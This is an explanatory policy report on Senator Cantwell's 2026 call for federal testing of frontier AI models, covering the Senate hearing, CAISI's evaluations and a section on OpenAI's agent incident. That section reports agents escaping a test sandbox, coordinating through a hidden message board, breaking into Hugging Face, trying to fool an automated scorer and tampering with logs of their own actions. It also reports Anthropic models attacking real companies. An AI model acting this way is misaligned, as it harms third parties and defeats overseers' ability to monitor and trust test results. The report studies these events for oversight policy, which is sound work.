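# Senator Cantwell's Call for Federal Agencies to Lead the Testing of Frontier AI Models

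## What Cantwell said at the hearing of July 30, 2026

At a subcommittee hearing on AI and telecommunications networks on July 30, 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, argued against letting developers of advanced AI certify the safety of their own products and for bringing in the government's scientists and security experts. In her press release that day, she took the stronger position that the federal government, including the National Laboratories, must take the lead in testing frontier AI models. The National Laboratories are research laboratories of the US Energy Department, some of which design and maintain nuclear weapons. Cantwell is the ranking member, or senior minority-party member, of the US Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. She chaired the committee from 2021 to early 2025 and was the first woman to do so, according to the committee.

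A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The category has no fixed boundary. Legislators define it in their bills by the computing power used in training, cost, the model's capabilities or the size of the company behind it, and their choice determines who a rule would bind.

Pre-deployment testing means testing a model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards before its developer releases it. A tester might check whether the model can find and exploit software flaws or help someone make a pathogen, and whether a user can get around its refusals. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI, at the Trump administration's request, limited its GPT-5.6 models that summer to a small group of government-approved partners for about two weeks while the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran additional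 safety tests. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. OpenAI then released the models to the public. A White House official said that the administration had given no formal "green light" and that none was necessary, because companies take part in the review voluntarily.

Some developers publish their models' parameters, the numbers set during training that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can run or alter these open-weight models, and the developer cannot recall them. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the parameters on its own servers, so it can watch for misuse, tighten the safeguards later or cut off a customer.

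### A hearing about networks

The Subcommittee on Telecommunications and Media deals with the country's communications networks. Deb Fischer, a Nebraska Republican, chairs it, and Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, is its ranking member. The subcommittee had already held a hearing on threats to those networks, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Signal Under Siege*, in December 2025.

Fischer's July hearing focused instead on what AI requires of networks and what it can do for them. In the Senate Commerce Committee's announcement, *Intelligent Networks* (2026), she proposed to examine how the government could help by removing regulations that discourage investment in advanced networks. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the full committee, spoke in the same announcement of cutting red tape and of a race with China. Fischer said the hearing was "not intended to be a referendum on the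 merits of artificial intelligence," according to her prepared remarks in the committee's *Fischer Leads Hearing on AI in Communications Networks* (2026).

Three of the four witnesses kept to that subject. Jonathan Spalter, head of USTelecom, the trade association of broadband providers, called government permitting the biggest barrier to AI-ready connections and asked Congress to pass three bills to speed it up (Spalter 2026, *Oral Testimony of USTelecom President & CEO Jonathan Spalter*). Bob Everson, a chief architect at the network equipment maker Cisco, reported that in a company test an AI agent generated up to 450 percent more traffic than a person doing the same task. He used this to argue for faster permits, more radio spectrum and American leadership in wireless network technology (Everson 2026, *Statement of Bob Everson*). Dan Watermeier of the Nebraska Public Service Commission,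 the state's regulator, spoke for rural users. He argued that AI is useful to the average citizen only with a broadband connection, and that fiber is the most durable way to provide one (Watermeier 2026, *Intelligent Networks*).

Witnesses and senators discussed security as a matter of defending networks. Spalter (2026), in *Written Testimony of Jonathan Spalter*, warned that America's adversaries were using AI to attack infrastructure faster and on a larger scale. He proposed renewing the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about threats with one another and with the government. Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, asked how much such sharing mattered against AI-enabled attacks. Spalter answered that it was critical and that the authorization would expire at the end of September, according to Fierce Network's *America's AI future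 depends on fiber, permitting reform, telecom execs tell Congress*. In the opening statement that Cisco published, Everson described AI as a tool for defenders, citing models that tell legitimate AI traffic from anomalies, help isolate threats and guide operators in patching flaws. Luján also raised AI's effect on defense against cyberattacks and the oversight it would need, according to the Office of Senator Ben Ray Luján's *Ranking Member Luján Leads Telecommunications and Media Subcommittee Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*.

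In their written testimony, none of the three network witnesses addressed whether anyone should examine an AI model before its release. In the trade press, Fierce Network and Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Panel Hears Permitting Reform, Fiber Critical to Supporting AI Growth* (2026) followed the witnesses' emphasis by leading with permits and fiber, and neither mentioned Cantwell's questions.

### The exchange with Ramzanali

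The fourth witness was Asad Ramzanali, director of artificial intelligence and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator. He had been chief of staff and deputy director for strategy in the White House's science and technology office, and had worked for members of both houses of Congress. He was not on the witness list when Fischer announced the hearing. Cantwell told him that "we invited you here because we thought you could help us." She puts every question to him in the full text of their exchange, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cantwell Q&A* (2026).

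Cantwell began with cyberattacks. The week before, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its models had escaped a sandbox, a closed environment for testing, and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Cantwell recalled the committee's many hearings on cybersecurity and the attacks on telecommunications companies and a pipeline system, and said the new danger made those look like child's play. She said people know software can be buggy, but this software writes itself and goes off to attack other systems. She compared it to a corrosive chemical that could do damage without anyone noticing.

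The second threat Cantwell described was biological. She said AI could design viruses, toxins and new pathogens that are hard to detect and counter, and could give step-by-step instructions for engineering them. The third was nuclear. She said advanced models could help solve important problems, but people could also use them for uranium enrichment and the design of bomb triggers, which would put that knowledge within reach of many more people around the world. She cited a recent incident for the cyber threat, but no case or test result for the other two.

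What, she asked, did the country need to put in place? Ramzanali gave three answers:

- Operators of critical infrastructure need to harden their systems.
- Testing before deployment can show what kinds of threats are coming, and "this is the role of government." The government employs biologists and nuclear weapons experts, some of them at the National Laboratories, and should deploy all of them.
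- Each threat has its own supply chain, and policymakers should look at every part of it.

Ramzanali illustrated the last point with biology. Besides any help from a model, someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs biological agents and may use cloud labs, which run experiments that customers order remotely. Each of these is a point where someone could stop an attack. Even a good test of the model therefore measures only one part of the danger, and he did not present testing as sufficient. He credited both the Biden and Trump administrations with progress on some of these questions, but thought the government was still moving in small steps while the threats changed quickly.

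Cantwell then asked Ramzanali to agree that people "shouldn't be fearful" about national security organizations taking part in the work. She said, without naming anyone, that some were proposing self-certification and speed. She wanted quick agreement instead on "the right security layers," for both safety and competitiveness, and said this often took some of the smartest people in the federal government, particularly on biological or nuclear weapons. Ramzanali agreed. He said that a "self-certification voluntary regime" did not match the scale of the problem, and that the country does not accept paperwork as the response to massive safety and security concerns in any other domain.

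That phrase combines two things that can occur separately. Under self-certification, the developer itself declares that its model meets a standard, and a law could require it to do so. In a voluntary regime, the developer chooses whether to take part, even if someone else does the testing. CAISI's work on GPT-5.6 was voluntary, but it was not self-certification. A senator who objects only to self-certification could be satisfied with more reviews of that kind, while one who also objects to voluntary arrangements needs a statute.

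Cantwell then remarked that self-certification had not worked out in aviation either, and again raised the danger of an AI attack spreading through a system on its own. Ramzanali said that Americans should not accept a future in which such attacks on banks, hospitals and telecommunications become routine. Cantwell, already over her time, asked where to begin on an international regime and suggested looking at how non-proliferation regimes had worked. No one in the exchange argued against federal testing. Industry witnesses sat at the same table, but Cantwell did not ask them whether they favored it.

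### The transcript and the press release

The demand that federal agencies lead the testing comes from the Senate Commerce Committee's release, *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*. Its first paragraph says Cantwell "made clear" at the hearing that the federal government must take the lead in testing frontier models, and lists the National Laboratories and experts in cybersecurity, biodefense and nuclear security.

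In the transcript, Cantwell does not use the words "testing" or "frontier," or speak of anyone taking the lead. Ramzanali brings up testing. Cantwell comes closest to the release's claim in her question about national security organizations, where she uses the word "involved." An agency could be involved by running the tests itself, advising a private tester, or receiving the results, and only the first of these is clearly leading.

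The release leaves out the question about fear, so Cantwell's remarks on self-certification directly follow Ramzanali's answer on testing and look like an endorsement of it. It also omits the aviation remark, the details about uranium and bomb triggers, and the closing discussion of an international regime. The release does link to the complete transcript.

It is still reasonable to take federal leadership as the position Cantwell wanted on the record. The press release went out on her behalf, she said nothing at the hearing that contradicts it, and she agreed with a witness who had just called testing the government's role. But the transcript contains little argument that federal agencies should lead the testing rather than just take part in it. The best reason in it is Ramzanali's, that the government already employs the relevant experts. That reason is strongest for nuclear weapons, because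 governments keep the designs secret and few outsiders could tell whether a model's answer was correct. It is weaker for software, where private companies have much of the expertise.

### What Ramzanali's written testimony adds

Ramzanali argued for compulsory testing more fully in his written testimony. Most of *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali* (Ramzanali, 2026) covers other matters, including fair treatment of the startups that build on AI models, local control over data centers, and what he regards as a financial bubble in AI. The passage on testing is brief but more definite than anything in the oral exchange.

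It first describes the existing regime for cybersecurity. Companies voluntarily test their models, attack them to find weaknesses and disclose incidents. Government agencies publish best practices and work with companies under individual arrangements. Researchers report the vulnerabilities they find. Ramzanali judged this regime insufficient and proposed two requirements to replace it.

The first would require telecommunications carriers to strengthen their defenses. In January 2025, after the Chinese state-sponsored group Salt Typhoon broke into several carriers' networks, the Federal Communications Commission ordered carriers to secure them. It reversed the order that November in favor of voluntary commitments. Ramzanali wanted the requirement restored.

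The second falls on AI developers. Ramzanali called for "mandatory pre-deployment testing by government agencies," citing cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons as reasons. The agencies would work with infrastructure operators and technology companies to fix the vulnerabilities that testing found. The government would also require measures to reduce the risks that testers identified.

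These two uses of a test need different powers. At the hearing, Ramzanali presented testing chiefly as early warning, so that the government can tell a hospital or a phone company to patch its systems in time. Testers need access to the model and a head start of some weeks for that, but no authority over its release. To require mitigations, somebody has to decide that a risk is too high, specify or approve a remedy, and hold the developer to it.

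Open-weight models make the second use harder. Ramzanali wanted the testing requirement to apply to both open-weight and closed-weight models, but with different mitigations, because their makers can address risks in different ways. He also said that no testing requirement should result in a ban on open-weight models, which in his view improve competition, make research possible and help defenders respond to intrusions. He noted that more than 150 startups and several large companies had just made similar points in two letters. According to Lau and colleagues, the startups were responding to reports that the administration might ban Chinese open-weight models, which many of them rely on because the models are cheaper.

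Suppose, though, that testers find that an open-weight model gives real help in making a pathogen. Its developer cannot rely on filters or monitoring after publication, because anyone who downloads the model can remove them. The developer would have to remove the ability before publishing, and if that failed, the only sure remedy would be to withhold the model. Ramzanali did not say whether his limit would allow a regulator to require this. If the limit protects open-weight models only as a class, a regulator could still block a single dangerous one. If it protects each model, regulators could require less mitigation for open-weight models than for others, even though open-weight models cannot be recalled once published.

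### Questions the exchange left open

Cantwell spoke of "national security organizations" and Ramzanali of "government agencies." The only institutions either named as a source of testers were the National Laboratories, which belong to the Energy Department. Neither mentioned CAISI, which belongs to the Commerce Department and was already testing models for the government. A system with one body in charge would be quite different from one that divided the work by type of threat.

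It is also unclear which models the government would test. The word "frontier" in the release implies only the most capable ones, but Ramzanali's testimony contains no threshold, and as worded, the requirement would cover a small university model as well as OpenAI's largest. Lau and colleagues report that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, also supported mandatory safety testing that month, but only for "sufficiently capable" models, open or closed, and that he opposed a categorical ban on open-weight models. Neither Cantwell nor Ramzanali explained how an American requirement would bind a foreign developer that publishes its model online.

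The timing of the test also matters. The model that attacked Hugging Face was still in OpenAI's own testing program, so a rule that takes effect only at public release would not have applied before the attack.

Cantwell added some detail in October with a framework of six principles, published in *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026). *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* (Stiffler, 2026) reports that the framework includes mandatory safety standards and continuous independent testing. Nobody at the July hearing discussed what should happen after a model fails a test. Ramzanali's required mitigations imply that a developer would have to act on the findings, but he did not say who would judge whether it had done enough, whether the government could delay or forbid a release in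 the meantime, how long a review might last, or what penalty a company would face for releasing the model anyway.

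## The OpenAI incident and the threats Cantwell named

When Cantwell raised the Hugging Face incident on July 30, OpenAI had published only a preliminary account. The company's full report came out on August 26, together with a separate analysis by two outside research organizations, METR and Redwood Research. The episode turned out to be longer and larger than she had described. It began in May, and OpenAI missed several chances to stop it.

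### From a test to an intrusion

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets that developers share. OpenAI's models reached it during a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym, in which a model has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI (2026) explained in its first disclosure that it wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran them without the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work. The sandbox gave the models no direct internet access, but it let them fetch software through an internal service that was connected to the internet.

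The models worked as agents, taking actions on a computer over many steps without a person directing each one. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble to May 12, when an agent in a training run left a note for other agents in the internal service. Two weeks later an agent got onto the internet through the service. On July 4 the agents' traffic took the service down. OpenAI's security staff opened an incident the next day, closed weaknesses they had found and rebuilt the service, which also erased the notes. The people leading that response did not realize that agents had been using the service as a message board, although another team had seen an agent do so in late May. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests, and by July 8 agents had set up a new board and were back on the internet.

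On July 9 an agent broke into a customer's application on Modal, an AI cloud platform. The next day another agent found working Hugging Face account credentials on the public internet and shared them. Over the following weekend, agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. They then copied a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. METR and Redwood identified about 1,200 agents that had used the board and about 700 that joined the attack, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Some agents read the board and declined to take part.

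Hugging Face's staff detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing where it came from. On July 16 the company announced that an autonomous AI system had run the entire attack. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attacker accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on the platform. It was still checking whether the attacker had accessed customer or partner data. The company rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement.

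OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data, Forlini reports. Meanwhile, the agents were moving through OpenAI's internal networks, where they gained full administrator access to a research cluster. An alert on July 19 prompted an investigation. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and publicly acknowledged responsibility on July 21. It has since said that the events did not affect its customers' data or its products.

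A week after that disclosure, OpenAI added that the agents had entered four accounts on four other services. They relayed traffic through one, stored data in another and only read the remaining two. The company had also found a few more accounts entered during other evaluations. On July 20, it had described a separate case in which a pre-release model escaped a sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

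The agents' reason for attacking Hugging Face became clearer only in August. OpenAI had first said they were seeking the test's solutions, and Ramzanali repeated this in his testimony. METR and Redwood found that the agents already had a way to produce the answer to any task. The agents spent most of their effort trying to make the automated scorer accept the answers as legitimately obtained, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's own version of the scorer did not include the check they were trying to get around, so the intrusion did not improve their scores.

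The same effort included a large project to tamper with the logs of the agents' own actions. This should worry model testers inside and outside government, who rely on such logs to tell whether a model solved a problem or cheated.

### What OpenAI missed

OpenAI already had a tool that might have prevented the attack. In many of its training runs, it monitors the models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work, for signs of misconduct, but it did not run those monitors on the ExploitGym tests. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. It made that estimate with hindsight, after studying the attack and improving its monitoring.

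Because of the missing safeguards, the incident is also limited evidence of how the models that customers use would behave. When OpenAI reran ExploitGym with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions, the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. But those protections would not come with stolen parameters or an equally capable open-weight model.

OpenAI locked away the research model that had led the attack and paused part of the training of its latest models. In late August, its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. Staff who receive the most serious alerts must now pause the activity that triggered the alert unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

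OpenAI limited the outside review. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the researchers spent six days on the company's premises. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 agent transcripts and asked them to examine only July 7 to 13, which left out the weeks in May and June when its staff saw the first signs. Ramzanali had called in July for the Senate Commerce Committee to investigate the incident itself. Unlike an invited reviewer, a committee can subpoena material that a company doesn't want to hand over.

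All this strongly supports outside oversight of how companies run their tests. It supports government testing before release less directly, because OpenAI never intended to release the model that led the attack. To prevent a similar incident, a law would have to cover models that a company uses only internally.

### Anthropic's three cases

On the day of the hearing, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also entered outside systems during tests. OpenAI's announcement had prompted the company to review 141,006 evaluation runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, the earliest from April (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

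- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web domain matched the name of a fictional target. It extracted credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model took and used.
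- An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, and stopped when it recognized that the target was real.

Two of the three companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. It was still trying to reach the third.

Unlike OpenAI's agents, these models did not have to break out of their test environment to reach the internet. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was live because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the environment. Anthropic therefore considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model pursues something its makers did not want.

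That is a company's assessment of its own product, and the details support it best for the research model. Opus 4.7 identified the system as real in all four of its runs but did not stop for that reason in any of them. Mythos 5 noted in its reasoning that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet was real, then dismissed that possibility, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026. Anthropic was arranging for METR to review the transcripts.

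### Containment is a problem for any tester

A federal agency that tested the same models would have the same difficulty containing them. It, too, would want to run them with the filters off to find out what they can do at their most dangerous, and it would need targets realistic enough to make the results meaningful. The agency would also be an outside tester, as Irregular was, so the arrangement would depend on two organizations having the same understanding of which systems were connected.

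One remedy is an air gap, which means running the test on a system with no connection to outside networks. Ramzanali mentioned that others had suggested this for OpenAI's test. It would have prevented the models from reaching outside companies in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's cases. But the model has to run on the isolated system, so a developer would have to either give the agency a copy of its most valuable asset or build an isolated facility for government staff to use. The test would also be less realistic. Anthropic called for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access against the risk.

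Researchers quoted by Axios did not expect better security controls alone to prevent further incidents as agents become more capable. If they are right, containment will fail in some federal tests too, and the government would then be the source of an attack on a private company. Neither Cantwell nor Ramzanali discussed this at the hearing. An agency could avoid part of the risk by setting containment and monitoring rules and inspecting companies' compliance, while leaving the most hazardous tests at the companies, where the models already are. That would be a narrower federal role than the one in Cantwell's press release.

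### The evidence on cyberattacks

Of the three threats Cantwell named, the cyber threat has by far the best public evidence. Some of that evidence concerns people using AI to attack others. According to Ramzanali, Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a Chinese group had used Claude in a campaign that appears to have compromised Vietnamese telecommunications providers and government databases. That November, the company said it had disrupted an espionage campaign in which a Chinese state-linked group manipulated Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, to automate most of the work. The campaign targeted 30 organizations but did not necessarily breach them. Anthropic called it the first documented large-scale cyberattack of its kind.

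In both campaigns, people chose the targets and misused a product that was already on the market. A test before release might have shown how useful Claude could be to them, but catching them required monitoring how customers used the model after release.

Measurements from 2026 also support this. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had together produced at least one correct answer to 700 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, counting all attempts, though the events of July raise the question of how many of those answers came from cheating. OpenAI acknowledged in its July disclosure that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had found GPT-5.6 Sol and similar models increasingly able to sustain complex, multi-step attacks over long periods. The British government was therefore already measuring the ability that most worried Cantwell.

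In the Hugging Face attack, the agents faced conditions that a test range can't reproduce. They found previously unknown flaws in systems in daily use, without access to the source code, and used them against a company that was defending itself. They also had advantages an ordinary attacker would lack, because OpenAI allowed some of them far more computation than its customers can buy and hundreds of agents pooled their work. OpenAI nevertheless expected many other developers' models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. If so, defenders will have little time to act on any early warning from a government test.

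Hugging Face's investigators first tried to analyze the attack with commercial frontier models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish someone studying malicious code from someone using it. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines, and did in hours what would usually have taken days. Hugging Face added that this was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. The episode is a concrete example of Ramzanali's claim that open-weight models help defenders. It also shows that a safeguard a regulator might require after a test can hinder the people it is meant to protect.

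### Biological and nuclear weapons

For biology, a randomized trial gives a more reassuring picture than Cantwell's description. In the trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), 153 novices worked in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. The laboratory setting is the strength of the design, because a model that answers biology exam questions very well may still be of little use to a beginner who has never handled a cell culture.

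The trial can't settle the matter, though, because a study of 153 people could easily miss a modest benefit. The models were also more than a year old by the time of the hearing. The participants were beginners, but Cantwell spoke of entirely new pathogens, which trained biologists are best placed to make with a model's help.

Anthropic later rated these two dangers separately. It has a lower threshold for models that could help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for models that could help with novel weapons. In its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, published in September 2026, it treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of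 a sudden jump in ability. By Anthropic's assessment, concern about known weapons is already justified, while the new pathogens Cantwell described remain a danger to watch for. Anthropic made both judgments about its own models, which is the practice Cantwell objects to.

There is very little public evidence on whether AI models can help someone build a nuclear weapon. A convincing public test of whether a model can help with uranium enrichment or the design of a bomb trigger would have to include the questions and the correct answers, and governments are trying to protect those answers. Outsiders can therefore infer almost nothing from the lack of published results about how large the danger is. A bomb maker also needs nuclear material as well as knowledge, and enriching uranium takes specialized equipment on an industrial scale. If government experts ran such tests, the public would have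 to take much of their findings on trust.

### Salt Typhoon and the telecommunications carriers

Cantwell had reason to raise these issues at a telecommunications hearing, since she had been pressing carriers for more than a year about Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that had infiltrated at least eight US communications companies. The intrusions became public in September 2024. The group reached the systems carriers use for lawful wiretaps. This let it locate users and intercept the calls and texts of prominent people, including Donald Trump, JD Vance and Kamala Harris during the 2024 campaign, according to Ramzanali. The FBI later counted more than 200 US organizations among the group's targets, a figure Cantwell cited in a letter published in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Demands AT&T, Verizon CEOs Come Clean on Salt Typhoon Hacks*.

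The attackers did not need advanced tools. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) attributed the intrusions to publicly known vulnerabilities and other avoidable weaknesses in *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025). Claude likewise got into real companies' systems with basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords. Networks with such flaws are exposed even to AI models well below the frontier, and testing the most capable models would not stop those weaker ones. Ramzanali also proposed that the government require carriers to strengthen their defenses, which may do more good for them than testing.

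On January 16, 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the FCC issued the short-lived security requirement that Ramzanali wanted restored. It based the requirement on a 1994 wiretapping law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act. The ruling took effect immediately, Cybersecurity Dive reported, and the FCC also proposed that a wide range of providers adopt plans for managing cybersecurity risks. Three trade associations, including USTelecom, asked the FCC to reconsider. USTelecom's president, Jonathan Spalter, was a witness at the July hearing.

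On November 20, 2025, under a new chairman, Brendan Carr, the FCC voted two to one to rescind the ruling and withdraw the proposal. It said the earlier commission had misread the 1994 law, which requires carriers to make lawful wiretaps possible within a certain part of their networks, as governing security practices in every part. The FCC also objected that its predecessors had decided the question without public input, and called their approach too broad and vague to be an effective response to Salt Typhoon. It considered the ruling unnecessary because carriers had since agreed to patch vulnerable equipment faster, review who has access to their systems, hunt for intruders more actively and share more information.

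Its account of those commitments drew on a letter that lawyers had filed for CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association and another of the three petitioners. Commissioner Anna Gomez dissented, arguing in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2025) that Salt Typhoon had shown how few incentives force companies to fix such weaknesses. Cantwell also objected. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Experts Agree U.S. Communications Networks Remain Vulnerable Following Salt Typhoon Hack*, she had asked the heads of AT&T and Verizon in June for documents proving that they had repaired their networks, and neither company had supplied any. In February 2026 an FBI official still described the threat from Salt Typhoon as ongoing.

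By July 2026, Cantwell had watched the FCC accept an industry's assurances in place of a binding rule, and had failed to get evidence that the assurances were sound. That history helps explain her impatience with self-certification for AI. The FCC's legal objection also points to a risk for supporters of mandatory testing. The January ruling rested on a new reading of an old law, and a new majority undid it within ten months. A testing requirement would be more durable if Congress wrote it into a statute, as the bills that followed the OpenAI incident aimed to do.

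## The federal agencies and laboratories that would do the testing

As of 2026, the main candidates to run any tests required by a new federal law were CAISI, the National Laboratories, the National Nuclear Security Administration (which oversees three of the laboratories), the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and biodefense experts in several departments. Some had already tested commercial models, but they needed the developer's consent to test a model before release because no federal law required developers to submit their models.

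### CAISI

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute at a summit in Britain in November 2023 and placed it within NIST, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. In August 2024, the institute announced its first research and testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, MeriTalk reports. It later tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet jointly with its British counterpart.

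The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025 and changed its instructions. The Department of Commerce told it to look for security vulnerabilities in adversaries' AI systems and to develop tests with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies. It also told CAISI, which tests American companies' products, to defend those companies' interests abroad by guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

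On May 5, 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had renegotiated its two older agreements to match the new administration's priorities. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements allow CAISI to evaluate models before and after release and do research with the developers. Developers frequently provide versions with reduced or no safeguards. Staff from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the testing can happen on classified systems. By that date, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them of models not yet released.

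The agreements do not let CAISI order a developer to fix a problem or delay a release. NIST mentions only "voluntary product improvements." Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that nobody in the government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI.

CAISI's parent department, Commerce, can block a model. In 2026 it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them offline for a time. CAISI seems to have tested one of the models days earlier, but Transformer found that the results had little influence on the decision, which presidential advisers and business leaders fought over. Even a technically sound test may have no effect if the officials with legal power don't have to consider it.

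CAISI also had an unstable year. In April the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) broke the news ten days before Cantwell's hearing. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. By late October the center's name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

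In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the AP story published by ABC News, reports that some critics feared officials might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and money. Cantwell's case for federal testers depends on their being more independent than the companies. They would be less tied to the companies' finances, but they would still be subject to political pressure, because the White House can dismiss the center's director within a week.

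### What CAISI has published

In April 2026, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It needed no agreement to do so. CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks, or standardized sets of tasks, in hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. These are five of them:

| Benchmark | What it measures | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
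|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Difficult hacking puzzles | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private set) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |

DeepSeek's model came close to the American ones on the first two benchmarks, which are public and well known, but fell far behind on the other three. CAISI developed CTF-Archive-Diamond and PortBench itself. The tasks in PortBench and in this version of ARC-AGI-2 are not public, so developers have had little chance to train for them.

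CAISI combined the scores using a method from educational testing. The method assigns each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model has an even chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about twelve times DeepSeek's.

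DeepSeek reported that its model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, and it reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA-Diamond score to check its setup. The disagreement therefore came largely from DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks. This is good evidence for Cantwell's objection to self-certification, since a developer can report accurate scores and still make its model look better than it is. But only one of CAISI's nine benchmarks measured hacking, and none measured help with weapons.

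A test of another Chinese model came closer to the cyber threat Cantwell described. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish its parameters by July 27. On July 23, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They gave the model 41 known vulnerabilities in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser and measured how far it could get toward a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Hugging Face's investigators had used. It never reached the most serious stage, running code of its choice on the target, which the strongest models reached on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

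The testers also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

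This assessment gave defenders a few days' notice before the parameters were due to be published, the kind of early warning Ramzanali wanted. In June, before the assessment appeared, the administration had ordered CAISI to pause public reports on model reviews while agencies carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited The Wall Street Journal. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected that published findings help researchers and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. In his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), he asked the White House to allow as much publication as possible. The Kimi K3 assessment was at least one exception to the pause, but the AP still described CAISI in November as having stopped publishing its research.

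### The nuclear weapons laboratories

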